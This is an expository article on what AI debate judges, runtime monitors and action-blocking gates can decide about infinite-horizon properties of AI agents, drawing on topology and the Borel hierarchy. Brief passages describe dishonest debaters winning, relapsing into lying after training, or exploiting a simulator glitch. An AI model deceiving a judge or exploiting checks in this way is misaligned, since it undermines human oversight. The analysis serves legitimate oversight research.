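# Judging infinite-horizon properties with finite checks: what debate and verification protocols can decide

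## Debates, infinite plays and the judge who stops

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two AI models argue over a question in front of a judge, usually a person or a weaker model, who reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts it among the primary approaches to scalable oversight, a group of training methods that use AI systems to help people supervise AI systems.

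A judge in a debate works from a finite record, but many of the things people want from an AI system have no last step. A customer-service agent, for example, should never leak a customer's data and should keep answering, however long it runs. Whether it does so depends on an unending sequence of events, which no judge can read to the end. Topologists, logicians and computer scientists studied this problem long before anyone proposed AI debate, much of it in the theory of infinite games and in runtime verification, the practice of watching a running program for breaches of its specification. Their work bears directly on which goals a judge can decide after finitely many steps, and on how much two debaters can help.

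### The debate game of 2018

In the basic game, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge an instruction something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

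Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument from a huge tree of possible ones, rather than a list of everything relevant to the choice. Strong opponents have an incentive to steer the debate to the other side's weakest point.

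Training rewards the winner. The two debaters can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as Go programs have done. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggest training another model to predict the human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, the agent can answer without a debate. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a small early test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest agent each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time.

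The theory also depends on the limit on statements. The best-known result about debate, that ideal debaters let a fast judge settle every problem in the complexity class PSPACE, assumes debates of polynomial length. For an agent that acts in the world, Irving and colleagues prescribe one debate per action, since each action depends on what happened after the previous one. An agent that never stops acting would then generate an endless series of finite debates, none of which would give a verdict on the whole series.

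### Plays, prefixes and five goals

A *play* is an infinite sequence containing every step a system or a pair of debaters ever takes. A *prefix* is the finite part of a play seen so far. A *property*, or *goal*, is the set of plays that count as satisfying it. A *judge* is a rule that reads finite information and returns a verdict. Unless stated otherwise, it must stop on every play. Runtime verification uses nearly the same vocabulary. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) describes the system's behaviour as infinite and only the observation of it as finite.

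The test cases are five goals for a service agent that emits exactly one mark at every step: a *request* (a customer has asked for something), an *answer*, a *leak* (of something confidential) or an *idle* mark. The mark at step n, counting from 1, is xₙ, and the number of answers in the first n steps is Aₙ.

| Goal | Exact condition on the play |
|---|---|
| It never leaks | for every n, xₙ is not a leak |
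| It answers at least once | for some n, xₙ is an answer |
| It answers infinitely often | for every m there is an n ≥ m such that xₙ is an answer |
| It leaks only finitely often | there is an m such that, for every n ≥ m, xₙ is not a leak |
| In the long run at least 90% of steps are answers | for every ε > 0 there is an m such that, for every n ≥ m, Aₙ/n ≥ 0.9 − ε |

An agent can meet some of these goals and fail others. One that leaks at step 1 and answers for ever after fails only the first. One that answers only at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on answers infinitely often, although its share of answers sinks towards zero. The last goal needs careful wording because the share of answers may never settle. For example, an agent might alternate between blocks of answers and blocks of idle marks, each block ten times as long as everything before it. Its share of answers would rise above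 90% by the end of every answer block and fall below 10% by the end of every idle block. This play fails the last goal as stated here, though a judge who happened to check only at the ends of answer blocks would see a share above 90% each time.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge picks a number N before the play begins, reads N steps and rules. The 2018 debate protocol has this kind of judge. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) classes that protocol as decidable because every dialogue has bounded length, so a program that replays and checks it always halts.

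Other judges let the stopping step depend on the play. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), the prompt for an AI judge lets it choose on each turn whether to continue the debate or end it with a vote, instructs it to use as few rounds as accuracy allows, and sets a maximum number of rounds. With this cap, a fixed-step judge could do the same job by reading up to the maximum and ignoring the surplus. Without a cap, the two can differ. If the judge reads k more statements after an opening statement that may name any number k, every debate ends but no single bound covers them all. Such a judge may not wait for an event that might never come. The rule "Read until the first answer, then approve" does not qualify, because it never gives a verdict on a play that contains only idle marks.

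Who chooses the stopping point also matters. Irving and colleagues would end the holiday debate when a debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels sure. A judge could feel sure after hearing "Bali" without yet having thought about passports.

A third judge never stops. It gives a verdict after every step and may revise it. It succeeds on a play if its verdict is correct and no longer changes from some step onward, though nobody has to know when that step has passed. For "it never leaks", the judge can answer yes until the first leak and no from then on. This makes it eventually right on every play, but it may later withdraw a yes given at any particular step.

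Runtime verification monitors are stricter. After each prefix, a monitor outputs true, false or "don't know yet" (*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, 2025). The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that once it outputs true or false, no further observation can change that verdict. But a monitor may remain at "don't know yet" for ever. Amjad and colleagues give a standard example, the requirement that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement. Any prefix can be followed by requests for ever, which violates the requirement, or by acknowledgements for ever, which satisfies it, so the monitor can never output true or false.

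Bauer and colleagues, whose work Amjad and colleagues review, therefore devised a monitor with "presumptive" verdicts, which treat the play as though it ended at the present step and which later steps may overturn. Such a verdict may never settle. Suppose a light flashes on and off forever, and the goal is for it to be on infinitely often. The presumptive verdict depends on the last state observed, so it flips at every step. Debate can fail in a similar way. Irving and colleagues say that if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of a debate, the method is not working, and they propose asking for the judge's opinion at several points to check for this.

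The last kind of judge has *random access*, meaning it can inspect any step n without going through the earlier ones. A trusted simulation of the agent or a complete written record could provide this access. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge who queries chosen positions in a debate transcript far longer than anyone would want to read. In one of its protocols, a debater writes out an entire computation, the opponent points to one step it claims is faulty, and the judge checks only that step. All parties know the length of these transcripts in advance. On an endless play, a judge with random access can look as far ahead as it likes, but it still inspects only finitely many steps before it rules, and a leak may occur at any step it did not inspect.

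### Watching a play, or arguing about an infinite object

So far, the judge has ruled on a play, either step by step or by sampling it. A short, finite debate can also be about an infinite subject, and the judge then has a different task.

The post *topological debate framework*, on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of an engineer who wants to know whether the wings of a new aeroplane will snap. She trusts a simulator that runs at any positive resolution, such as a metre or a nanometre. She takes the true answer to be the one that all sufficiently fine resolutions give, but she does not know how fine is sufficient. She therefore asks two AI agents to name a resolution beyond which the result no longer changes. One agent is rewarded for convincing people that the wings are safe, and the other for convincing them that the wings will snap. She then runs the simulator once, at the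 finer of the two resolutions. The agent on the correct side can name a resolution that is fine enough, and the test will be at least that fine, so the result will favour that agent whatever resolution the opponent names.

Two bids and one finite run have settled an endless sequence of ever finer simulations. *lunatic at large s shortform* generalises the idea to any infinite computation that converges at an unknown rate. The debaters first settle on a step T after which the answer stays the same, then hold an ordinary debate about the finite computation up to T.

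The method depends heavily on the promise that the sequence converges to the truth. Commenters on the aeroplane example point out that this can fail if, for instance, the simulator has a glitch that appears when grid cells alternate in size. Both agents could then exploit the glitch at every level of refinement, and the answers might never settle. The post itself raises a more mundane objection, that an engineer with a fixed computing budget could skip the agents and run the finest simulation the budget allows. The bids are useful when resolution varies from place to place, because she can use them to decide where to make it finer, such as at the wing spars.

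### The objection that real horizons are finite

One could object that the difficulties of infinite plays are an artefact of the mathematics, because no actual deployment or debate is infinite. Hardware fails, companies retire products, and debates run out of time. If the service agent's log is certain to end at step N and the judge can read all of it, the judge can check each goal by reading to step N. Two of the five goals become trivial, since every finite log contains finitely many leaks and none contains infinitely many answers.

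The objection assumes an end that the judge knows about. Suppose the operators will switch the agent off one day and nobody can say which day. A judge who approves after n clean steps is then wrong about every deployment that lasts longer and leaks at step n + 1, and no choice of n escapes this. An infinite play is a convenient way of demanding a rule that holds up at every length. (A deployment that shuts down fits the model too: its play continues with idle marks for ever.)

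A judge can settle fewer goals when plays may end unseen at any point than when they are infinite. Amjad and colleagues discuss this variant, in which a next step is not guaranteed. In their own setting, a monitor can settle some non-trivial goals on every play, such as "the second mark is an answer". In the variant, Aceto and colleagues proved that a monitor can do this only for the goal that every log satisfies and the goal that none does. The empty log is one of the possible logs, so the monitor must give a verdict on it before seeing anything. Because verdicts are permanent, that verdict then applies to every log.

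Game theorists faced a similar choice with repeated games. When the players know which round is the last, a threat to punish someone after it is empty, so they play that round as if it stood alone. Threats in the round before are then empty too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. An infinite game has no last round, so this reasoning cannot start. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues more generally that a good model should describe a situation as the people in it perceive it. Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, start from the observation that a billion one-dollar bills and a billion and one look the same to almost anybody, and their theory treats very long horizons that people cannot tell apart as equivalent. This is decent support for infinite models of human players. It is weaker support for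 infinite models of a machine judge, which can count to a billion and one, so the case for those models has to rest on the lack of a bound on the game's length.

Games with a known but enormous bound on their length raise a different problem. Professional games of Go rarely last beyond 400 moves, but Irving and colleagues cite artificial games of more than 10⁴⁷ moves. They let a debater claim that a game will go on too long to resolve in a debate of, say, 100 steps. The debaters then test the claim by playing, with one trying to win quickly and the other trying to delay. If the game ends within 100 moves, the claim was false. Otherwise, the judge learns that the outcome depends on play too deep for this debate. In such cases, how much work checking takes matters more than whether the horizon is finite, so complexity theory is the better tool.

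### What the idealisation leaves out

The marks in the log are assumed to be true. Somebody has to recognise a leak before it can appear in the agent's play, and in practice this may be most of the work. Irving and colleagues similarly require that the evidence agents reveal to the judge in a debate not be a lie, because two debaters cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody ever uncovers it.

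Judges here also apply their rules without error, unlike people. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge may just go with what he or she already believed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments with debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges became more accurate after the debate, while the effect on weaker language models ranged from significant improvement to decline. A theorem about what an ideal judge can decide therefore gives an upper limit, and a given judge may fall well short of it.

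The debaters are idealised too. A proof that the honest side has a winning strategy shows only that the strategy exists, and training may never find it. Irving and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer practise it, and one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any study of scalable oversight should centre on learning.

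Finally, the five goals make only coarse distinctions. An agent that leaks once in a billion steps fails "it never leaks" just as much as one that leaks at every step, and a leak tomorrow counts the same as a leak in a thousand years.

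## What a finite transcript can settle

A judge who has read n steps of a play knows only that it is one of the infinitely many plays that begin with those n steps. The judge can rule without risk of error only when all of those plays deserve the same verdict. Topology, the mathematics of nearness and limits, exactly describes the goals for which every play eventually reaches such a point.

### Good and bad prefixes

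*Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) defines a prefix u as *good* for a goal P if every infinite play that begins with u belongs to P (uΣ^ω ⊆ P), and as *bad* if no such play does (uΣ^ω ∩ P = ∅). Here Σ is the set of possible marks, and uΣ^ω is the set of all infinite plays that begin with u. For the goal "it never leaks", the log "request, answer, leak" is bad because nothing later can undo the leak. The log "request, answer" is neither good nor bad. If a prefix is good or bad, all its extensions have the same status.

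These definitions give a distance between plays. If two different plays x and y agree on exactly their first k steps, their distance is d(x, y) = 2^(−k). For example, two plays that first differ at step 4 agree on the first three steps, so they are 1/8 apart. The ball of radius 2^(−r) around x contains the plays that share its first r + 1 steps, which are the plays a judge cannot tell apart from x after seeing only those steps.

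In topology, a set is open if each of its members has a ball around it that stays inside the set. Here this means that every play in P has a good prefix, so the open sets are the *guarantee properties*. A set is closed if its complement is open, so every play outside P has a bad prefix. The closed sets are the *safety properties*. A *clopen* set is both open and closed, so every play has a prefix that determines whether the play is in P.

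### What a judge who stops can decide

A passive judge who stops on every play can decide the clopen properties and no others. The proof has two halves.

Suppose first that a judge decides P correctly. On any play x, the judge stops after some prefix u and gives a verdict. On every other play that begins with u, the judge sees the same marks, so it stops at the same point and gives the same verdict. Since the verdict is correct for all these plays, either all of them belong to P or none do, so u is good or bad. Every play therefore has a good or a bad prefix, and P is clopen.

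Now suppose that P is clopen. The judge reads one step at a time and rules as soon as the prefix so far is good or bad. Every play has such a prefix, so the judge always stops, and the verdict is right by the definition of good and bad prefixes. Amjad and colleagues arrive at the same class for monitors and call it strong monitorability.

A judge who can inspect the steps of a play in any order can settle no more than one who reads them in sequence. When the judge rules, there is a furthest step m that it has inspected. It would make the same inspections and give the same ruling on any play with the same first m steps, so the prefix of length m is good or bad.

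If only finitely many marks are possible, then for each clopen goal there is a number N such that the first N steps settle every play. The argument is König's lemma, a standard result about infinite trees. A prefix is undecided if it is neither good nor bad. Suppose no such N exists. Then there are undecided prefixes of every length, and so infinitely many. The service agent has four marks, so at least one of the four possible first marks begins infinitely many undecided prefixes. At least one of the four ways to extend that mark by one step also begins infinitely many. Repeating this choice forever produces an infinite play whose prefixes are all undecided, because cutting an undecided prefix short leaves an undecided prefix. A clopen goal allows no such play, so N must exist.

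For the service agent, then, a judge who chooses when to stop can decide no more goals than one who fixes N in advance. Any goal that either judge can decide is equivalent to a finite table with a verdict for each of the 4^N possible opening logs, or 1,048,576 entries when N = 10.

With infinitely many possible marks, there may be no such bound, as in the debate whose opening statement sets the number of statements to come. Let each step be a positive whole number, and let the goal be that the number at step k + 1 is even, where k is the first number. If a player opens with N, the judge can't decide until step N + 1, so no fixed N is enough steps to decide every play. The proof above fails at its first choice because, although there are undecided prefixes of every length, they are spread over infinitely many openings, and those that open with k are at most k steps long.

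Whether a real debate falls under this exception depends on what counts as a step. If debaters type their numbers one digit at a time, each step has only finitely many possible symbols, but a debater can keep typing 9 forever without finishing the number. A judge who waits for the number to end will then never rule. Counting the whole number as a single move hides this problem by assuming that the debater finishes typing it.

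With infinitely many marks, there may also be goals that a judge can decide in principle but no program can. Suppose the first move names a number k and the goal is that the k-th computer program eventually halts. The first move settles every play, so the goal is clopen, but no program can compute the verdict for every k. With finitely many marks, a program can always decide a clopen goal by storing the verdicts in a finite table.

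### Where the running goals fall

| Goal | Good prefixes | Bad prefixes | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never leaks | none | every prefix that contains a leak | safety only |
| It answers at least once | every prefix that contains an answer | none | guarantee only |
| It answers infinitely often | none | none | neither |
| It does not leak in the first 1,000 steps | every prefix of at least 1,000 steps with no leak among the first 1,000 | every prefix with a leak among the first 1,000 steps | both, so clopen |

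A judge who must stop on every play can decide only the last of these. The judge can refute "it never leaks" by seeing a leak, but can never confirm it, because a leak could follow any clean log. Seeing one answer confirms "it answers at least once", but the judge can never refute it, because the first answer could always come later. No finite log can confirm or refute "it answers infinitely often", because any log could continue with answers forever or with idle marks forever. The two remaining goals, finitely many leaks and at least 90% answers in the long run, also have no good or bad prefixes, although they are at different levels of the Borel hierarchy.

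Adding a deadline can turn an uncheckable goal into one where a judge can at least detect a violation. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses availability, the requirement that a system never deny a user some resource forever. This is not a safety property, because any wait so far could still end. An older definition forbids only waits longer than a fixed maximum, and that is a safety property, because a judge can see the violation in the log once the time runs out. The same change works for the service agent, for example by requiring it to answer every request within ten steps. But this is a different goal, since an agent that always answers on the eleventh step fails it while meeting the original one.

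### Every goal has a safety part and a liveness part

Programmers had long used "safety" informally to mean that some bad thing never happens, and "liveness" to mean that some good thing eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined liveness formally. A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix of a program's execution has some continuation that satisfies the property. This means it has no bad prefixes, which are prefixes that no continuation can make satisfy the property. Topologists call such a set of executions dense. Alpern and Schneider argue that no looser definition would work, because a bad prefix would itself be a bad thing, and safety properties are the ones that rule out bad things.

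They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a goal P, the safety property can be the set S of plays that have no bad prefix for P, and the liveness property can be the set L of plays that belong to P or have a bad prefix for P.

S is a safety property because any play outside it has a bad prefix, and every other play with that prefix is also outside S. L is a liveness property because every prefix has a continuation in L. If the prefix is bad for P, all its continuations are in L, and if it is not, at least one is in P and therefore in L. A play in both S and L has no bad prefix, so it can be in L only by being in P. Every play in P is also in both S and L, so P = S ∩ L.

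Suppose, for example, that the agent must answer at least once and must not leak before its first answer. The bad prefixes are those in which a leak comes before any answer, so S is "no leak before the first answer", which an agent that idles forever satisfies. The construction gives L as "at some point it answers or leaks". Most people would write the liveness part as "it answers at least once", which works equally well because the decomposition is not unique. The construction always produces the weakest liveness part that, combined with S, gives the original property.

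The decomposition splits a specification into a safety property S and a liveness property L. A judge who reads only finite prefixes can detect any violation of S but no violation of L.

Alpern and Schneider's second theorem makes this picture less tidy. If there are at least two marks, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. For instance, "it never leaks" is equivalent to the following pair:

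- it never leaks, or from some step onward it only answers;
- it never leaks, or from some step onward it only idles.

After a leak, the agent can still satisfy one requirement by answering for ever or the other by idling for ever, but it cannot do both. A single leak therefore refutes the pair, although no finite log can refute either requirement alone. A developer who checks a specification line by line could wrongly conclude that none of it is testable. Gordon Plotkin, who proposed the topological description that Alpern and Schneider use, disliked their definition of liveness because the intersection of two liveness properties may not be a liveness property.

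### Verdicts that may never come

Runtime verification monitors may wait indefinitely, so limiting them to clopen goals is too restrictive. A monitor returns "true" on a good prefix, "false" on a bad one and "not yet known" on any other. The verdicts on two separate goals don't always determine the verdict on a compound goal. Before the first step, "it answers at some step" and "at some step it does something other than answer" are both not yet known, but the claim that at least one of them holds is already true. "It answers at some step" and "it leaks at some step" are also both not yet known, but here the claim that at least one holds is not yet known either. Amjad and colleagues solve this by tracking the sets of prefixes that settle each goal, and they show how to build the sets for a compound goal from those of its parts.

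A monitor is worth running only while a verdict is still possible. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix *ugly* if no finite extension of it is good or bad. After an ugly prefix, further monitoring only wastes resources. An undecided prefix is not necessarily ugly. For example, a log without answers is undecided for "it answers at least once", but one answer would settle it.

Amjad and colleagues compare several definitions of a monitorable goal. Three of them correspond to the size of the goal's *boundary*, the set of plays that have neither a good nor a bad prefix.

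| Definition | What it requires | Boundary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong monitorability | every play reaches a verdict | empty | no leak in the first 1,000 steps |
| Monitorability in Bauer and colleagues' sense | no prefix is ugly | contains no ball | it never leaks |
| Weak monitorability | at least one prefix gives a verdict | not the whole space | the second mark is idle, or it answers infinitely often |

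The example of weak monitorability shows how a monitor can lose the ability to reach a verdict. If the second mark is idle, the monitor can return "true" immediately. If it is anything else, only the requirement to answer infinitely often remains, and no later log can settle whether that requirement is met.

A goal is monitorable exactly when its boundary has empty interior, meaning that it contains no ball. Diekert and Leucker established this test, shown in the middle row, and Amjad and colleagues derived it independently. If u is an ugly prefix, no play that begins with u ever reaches a verdict, so the ball of plays beginning with u lies in the boundary. Conversely, if every play that begins with some prefix u lies in the boundary, no extension of u can be good or bad, because a play through that extension would reach a verdict and so lie outside the boundary. An ugly prefix therefore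 exists exactly when the boundary contains a ball. For "it never leaks", the boundary is the set of leak-free plays, which contains no ball because a leak can follow any prefix.

The earlier example of a goal on which a monitor never reaches a verdict, that every request eventually gets an answer, fails even the weakest of the three requirements. Every prefix has some continuations that satisfy the goal and others that violate it, so the boundary is the whole space and every prefix is ugly, including the empty one. The safety part of this goal is trivial, so the goal is purely a liveness property.

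All safety and guarantee properties are monitorable in Bauer and colleagues' sense, and so are all finite combinations of them, such as "it answers at least once and never leaks". Infinite combinations may not be. For example, "it answers at least i times" is monitorable for each number i, but requiring all of these at once means requiring infinitely many answers, which is not monitorable.

Monitorability guarantees only that a verdict always remains possible, not that one will ever arrive. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (2015) points out that monitorability depends on which plays the model includes. Suppose the service agent's log format has a fifth mark, "crash", and the goal is to answer infinitely often without ever crashing. A crash could follow any prefix and would settle the goal as false, so the goal is now monitorable. But if the agent never crashes, the monitor never reaches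 a verdict and gives no information about whether the agent answers infinitely often. Camerlo and Dagnino (2026), in *The complexity of being monitorable*, note a related consequence: in most spaces, monitorable sets can be arbitrarily complex. The definition limits how much room the undecided plays take up, but not how complex the goal can be among them.

*Monitorability of ω-regular languages* gives a procedure for deciding whether a goal is monitorable. The procedure works for any goal that a finite automaton reading infinite sequences can describe, which is a common class, and a developer can run it before building the monitor.

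### A judge who allows or blocks each step

A judge can instead sit between an agent and the world, where it must allow or block each proposed action, such as an email or a bank transfer, before the action takes effect. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, calls this kind of judge a gate and asks which policies it can enforce when actions are irreversible. The gate receives the actions that have already taken effect, the new proposal, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about them. Ray's theorem assumes that these answers are correct. If they can be wrong, the analysis needs a statistical treatment of error rates.

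Ray requires a gate to be *sound* and *transparent*. A gate is sound if the actions that take effect never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it lets every proposal through unchanged when the agent's proposals comply with the policy. Without the transparency requirement, the problem would be trivial for many policies, since a gate that blocks everything never lets a forbidden email through.

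Ray's theorem is that a gate can do both exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise which prefixes are bad. It excludes the empty policy, which no play satisfies. Ray proves it for gates with a finite set of control states, a limited number of memory registers and some counters. For gates that may run any program, the condition becomes that a program can decide whether a prefix is bad.

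The gate can soundly enforce a safety policy by keeping track of the actions so far and blocking any proposal that would create a bad prefix. It never blocks a compliant proposal.

The other direction holds because the gate decides each step without information about later ones. If P is not a safety property, some play x violates P although none of its prefixes is bad. Suppose the agent proposes x one step at a time. For every t, some compliant play has the same first t steps as x, and transparency requires the gate to allow step t of that play. The gate has the same information when the agent follows x, so it allows step t there too. It therefore allows all of x, which violates P. The gate must also be able to recognise bad prefixes, because running it on any finite log and checking whether it blocks a step is a way of recognising them.

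The proof needs a small repair. Ray's formal definition of soundness refers only to bad prefixes, which is harmless for safety policies. But if a policy has no bad prefixes, a gate that allows everything counts as sound, and the theorem would be false. The argument works if soundness also requires that every infinite play the gate allows satisfies the policy. Ray reasons this way in his main example.

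A gate that must allow or block each action when the agent proposes it cannot correctly enforce the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Suppose the agent's first proposal is a payment. If a confirmation will follow, the proposals comply and the gate must allow the payment. If none will ever follow, the gate should block it. The gate has the same information in both cases and cannot reverse the payment later. The problem remains even if the gate can replace proposed actions or randomize its decisions.

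The gate can enforce "it never leaks", which no judge who stops can decide. It refuses each leak as the agent proposes it, so it never has to declare the whole play clean. Ray's other examples include a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. Whether the gate can enforce the cap depends on how the policy is represented, because the gate needs a running total for every recipient and day, and registers alone cannot count. More expressive policy languages can be harder to analyze. If a language includes two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero, no program can tell for every policy in it whether the policy forbids anything.

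Schneider had found the same boundary in 2000 for mechanisms, such as firewalls and operating-system kernels, that watch a program and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. These mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, though he notes that they cannot enforce all of them. Basin et al. (2012) summarise his result as two conditions: the sequence of actions must be enough to tell whether the program complied, and nothing bad may happen on any prefix of a compliant run.

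The first condition matters for confidentiality. "It never leaks" is a safety property here because each leak is explicitly marked in the log. Schneider also considers information flow, which concerns what an observer could infer about a secret from a program's behaviour. That depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been different, so you cannot tell from a single log, even an infinite one, whether information has flowed. Monitors described as preventing information flow enforce a stricter rule, which may also block harmless runs.

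A mechanism that can hold actions back can enforce the policy that every payment is confirmed. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied such mechanisms in *Edit automata* (2005). An edit automaton can suppress an action and insert it later, so it can store the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both. If no confirmation comes, the payment never goes out. Ray proves that edit automata can enforce everything his gates can and more, and he attributes the difference to the assumption that actions can wait. Some actions can, such as a bank transfer held overnight. But if the seller confirms only after receiving the money, holding the payment back prevents the confirmation, and the policy is satisfied only because no payment is made.

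## Goals beyond finite checking: the Borel levels and definability

The three running goals that a judge cannot confirm or refute from any finite log are not all equally hard. The *Borel hierarchy* ranks sets of plays by how many rounds of countable union and complement it takes to build them from clopen sets, and a goal's level determines what a judge can still do with it.

### Building the levels

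The construction applies two operations to a list of sets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The union contains every play in at least one of the sets, and the intersection contains every play in all of them. Unions of clopen sets are the open sets, or Σ₁, and intersections of clopen sets are the closed sets, or Π₁. At the next level, unions of closed sets form Σ₂ and intersections of open sets form Π₂. Unions of Π₂ sets then form Σ₃, intersections of Σ₂ sets form Π₃, and so on. The complement of a Σ set is a Π set at the same level. Sets in both classes at level k form Δₖ, so Δ₁ is the class of clopen sets. Each level contains all the sets in the levels below it. A *Borel set* is a set that belongs to some level, including levels numbered by infinite ordinals, which come after all the finite ones.

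*Infinite Hex is arithmetic* (Törmä, 2023) gives a rule for finding a goal's Borel level. One writes the goal as a string of "for every number" (∀) and "there is a number" (∃), followed by a test that needs only finitely many steps of the play. Each ∀ is an intersection and each ∃ is a union, so the number of alternating blocks gives the level and the first block gives the class.

| Goal | Quantifiers | Class |
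|---|---|---|
| It never leaks | ∀n | Π₁ |
| It answers at least once | ∃n | Σ₁ |
| It answers infinitely often | ∀m ∃n ≥ m | Π₂ |
| It leaks only finitely often | ∃m ∀n ≥ m | Σ₂ |
| In the long run at least 90% of steps are answers | ∀ε ∃m ∀n ≥ m | Π₃ |

In the last row, it is enough to let ε run through 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which keeps the intersection countable.

A formula gives only an upper limit on a goal's complexity, since a simpler formula might define the same goal. The 90% goal has no simpler formula. The proof uses an infinite row of alarms, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the requirement that each alarm ring only finitely often. By a standard result of set theory, this requirement is Π₃ but not Σ₃. An agent responds to the rings in order. For each ring of alarm i, it idles until its share of answers has dropped to 0.9 − 1/(2i), then answers until the share is back above 0.9.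 When no ring is waiting, it answers. If every alarm rings finitely often, only finitely many dips go deeper than any given ε, so the agent meets the 90% goal. If alarm i rings infinitely often, the share drops to 0.9 − 1/(2i) infinitely often, and the agent fails. A Σ₃ formula for the 90% goal would therefore yield one for the alarms, which is impossible. This kind of translation, in which each output step depends on finitely many input steps, is called a Wadge reduction.

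Small changes of wording can move the long-run goal down a level. If the share must eventually stay above 90% by some fixed margin, the formula begins ∃ε ∃m ∀n ≥ m. The two ∃s merge into one block, so the goal is Σ₂. If the share only has to return to 90%, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often, the formula begins ∀ε ∀m ∃n ≥ m, and the goal is Π₂. The agent with ever longer blocks of answers and idle marks meets this weaker goal even though its share keeps falling below 10%.

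### The classes that specifications use

Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, arrive at the same levels through program specification. They start with any set Φ of finite logs, intuitively the moments when things are in order. A play has the *safety* property for Φ if all its prefixes are in Φ, the *guarantee* property if at least one is, the *recurrence* property if infinitely many are, and the *persistence* property if all but finitely many are. These four classes are Π₁, Σ₁, Π₂ and Σ₂, respectively.

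"Every request eventually gets an answer" is a recurrence property. Let Φ be the set of finite logs in which no request is waiting. If every request gets an answer, infinitely many prefixes of the full log are in Φ, because a single answer clears all earlier requests. If some request never gets an answer, no prefix that includes it is in Φ.

Manna and Pnueli add two classes of combinations. *Obligation* properties are the finite combinations, with "and", "or" and "not", of safety and guarantee properties. An example is "if it ever receives a request, it answers at least once", which says that the agent never receives a request or answers at least once. *Reactivity* properties combine recurrence and persistence in the same way, as in "if it receives infinitely many requests, it answers infinitely often". All six classes are closed under "and" and "or", but only obligation and reactivity are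 closed under "not". The denial of a recurrence property is a persistence property, for instance. (Names vary: Manna (2009), in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, uses "response" for recurrence.)

Part of the purpose was to give developers a checklist. A developer writing a specification for two programs that share a resource may require that they never use it at the same time but forget to require that each gets a turn. A system that never lets either program use the resource would satisfy that specification, much as an agent that stays idle forever never leaks.

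The older division into safety and liveness is too coarse for a judge, because "it answers at least once" and "it answers infinitely often" are both liveness properties, but a judge can confirm only the first. Splitting off a property's safety part does not make the rest easier to judge. Manna and Pnueli show that a property in any of the five classes other than safety is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property in the same class as the original.

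Many specifications lie no higher than this in the hierarchy. A finite automaton has finitely many states and moves from one to the next as it reads each mark. To judge an infinite play, it can use only the states that it visits infinitely often. A *parity automaton* numbers its transitions and accepts a play if, say, the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. The goals that such automata recognise are called *ω-regular*. Since the automaton's state after n steps depends only on those n steps, "transition t occurs infinitely often" is a Π₂ condition. Acceptance is a finite combination of such conditions, so every ω-regular goal is a reactivity property. Manna and Pnueli credit the results on these lower levels to Landweber's 1969 work. No finite automaton can recognise the 90% goal, because every finite combination of Π₂ sets is in Δ₃, and therefore in Σ₃, and the 90% goal is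 not in Σ₃.

### A judge who may change the verdict

A revising judge gives a verdict after every step and succeeds on a play if the verdict is eventually right and stays right. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, studied machines that may change their answer finitely often, without requiring that anyone be able to tell when the answer was final. His machine receives a whole number as input, so it lacks computing time rather than further observations. Gold's *Limiting Recursion*, in the same journal issue, studies the same idea. The philosopher Kevin Kelly applied it to scientific hypotheses in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996).

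The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains the attraction with an ornithologist who asks whether all ravens are black. If they are, an ornithologist who waits for certainty never answers. But one who says yes until a non-black raven appears, and no from then on, is eventually right in every case, like the judge of "it never leaks". In William James's phrase, "no bell tolls" to signal that the answer is final.

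A revising judge can succeed on every play exactly when the goal P is in Δ₂, that is, in both Σ₂ and Π₂. One direction of the proof follows from the definition of success. If the judge succeeds on every play, then P consists of the plays for which there is an m such that the verdict is yes at every step n ≥ m, which is a Σ₂ condition. P also consists of the plays on which, for every m, the verdict is yes at some step n ≥ m, which is a Π₂ condition. The two conditions pick out the same plays because a verdict that settles and is yes infinitely often must settle on yes.

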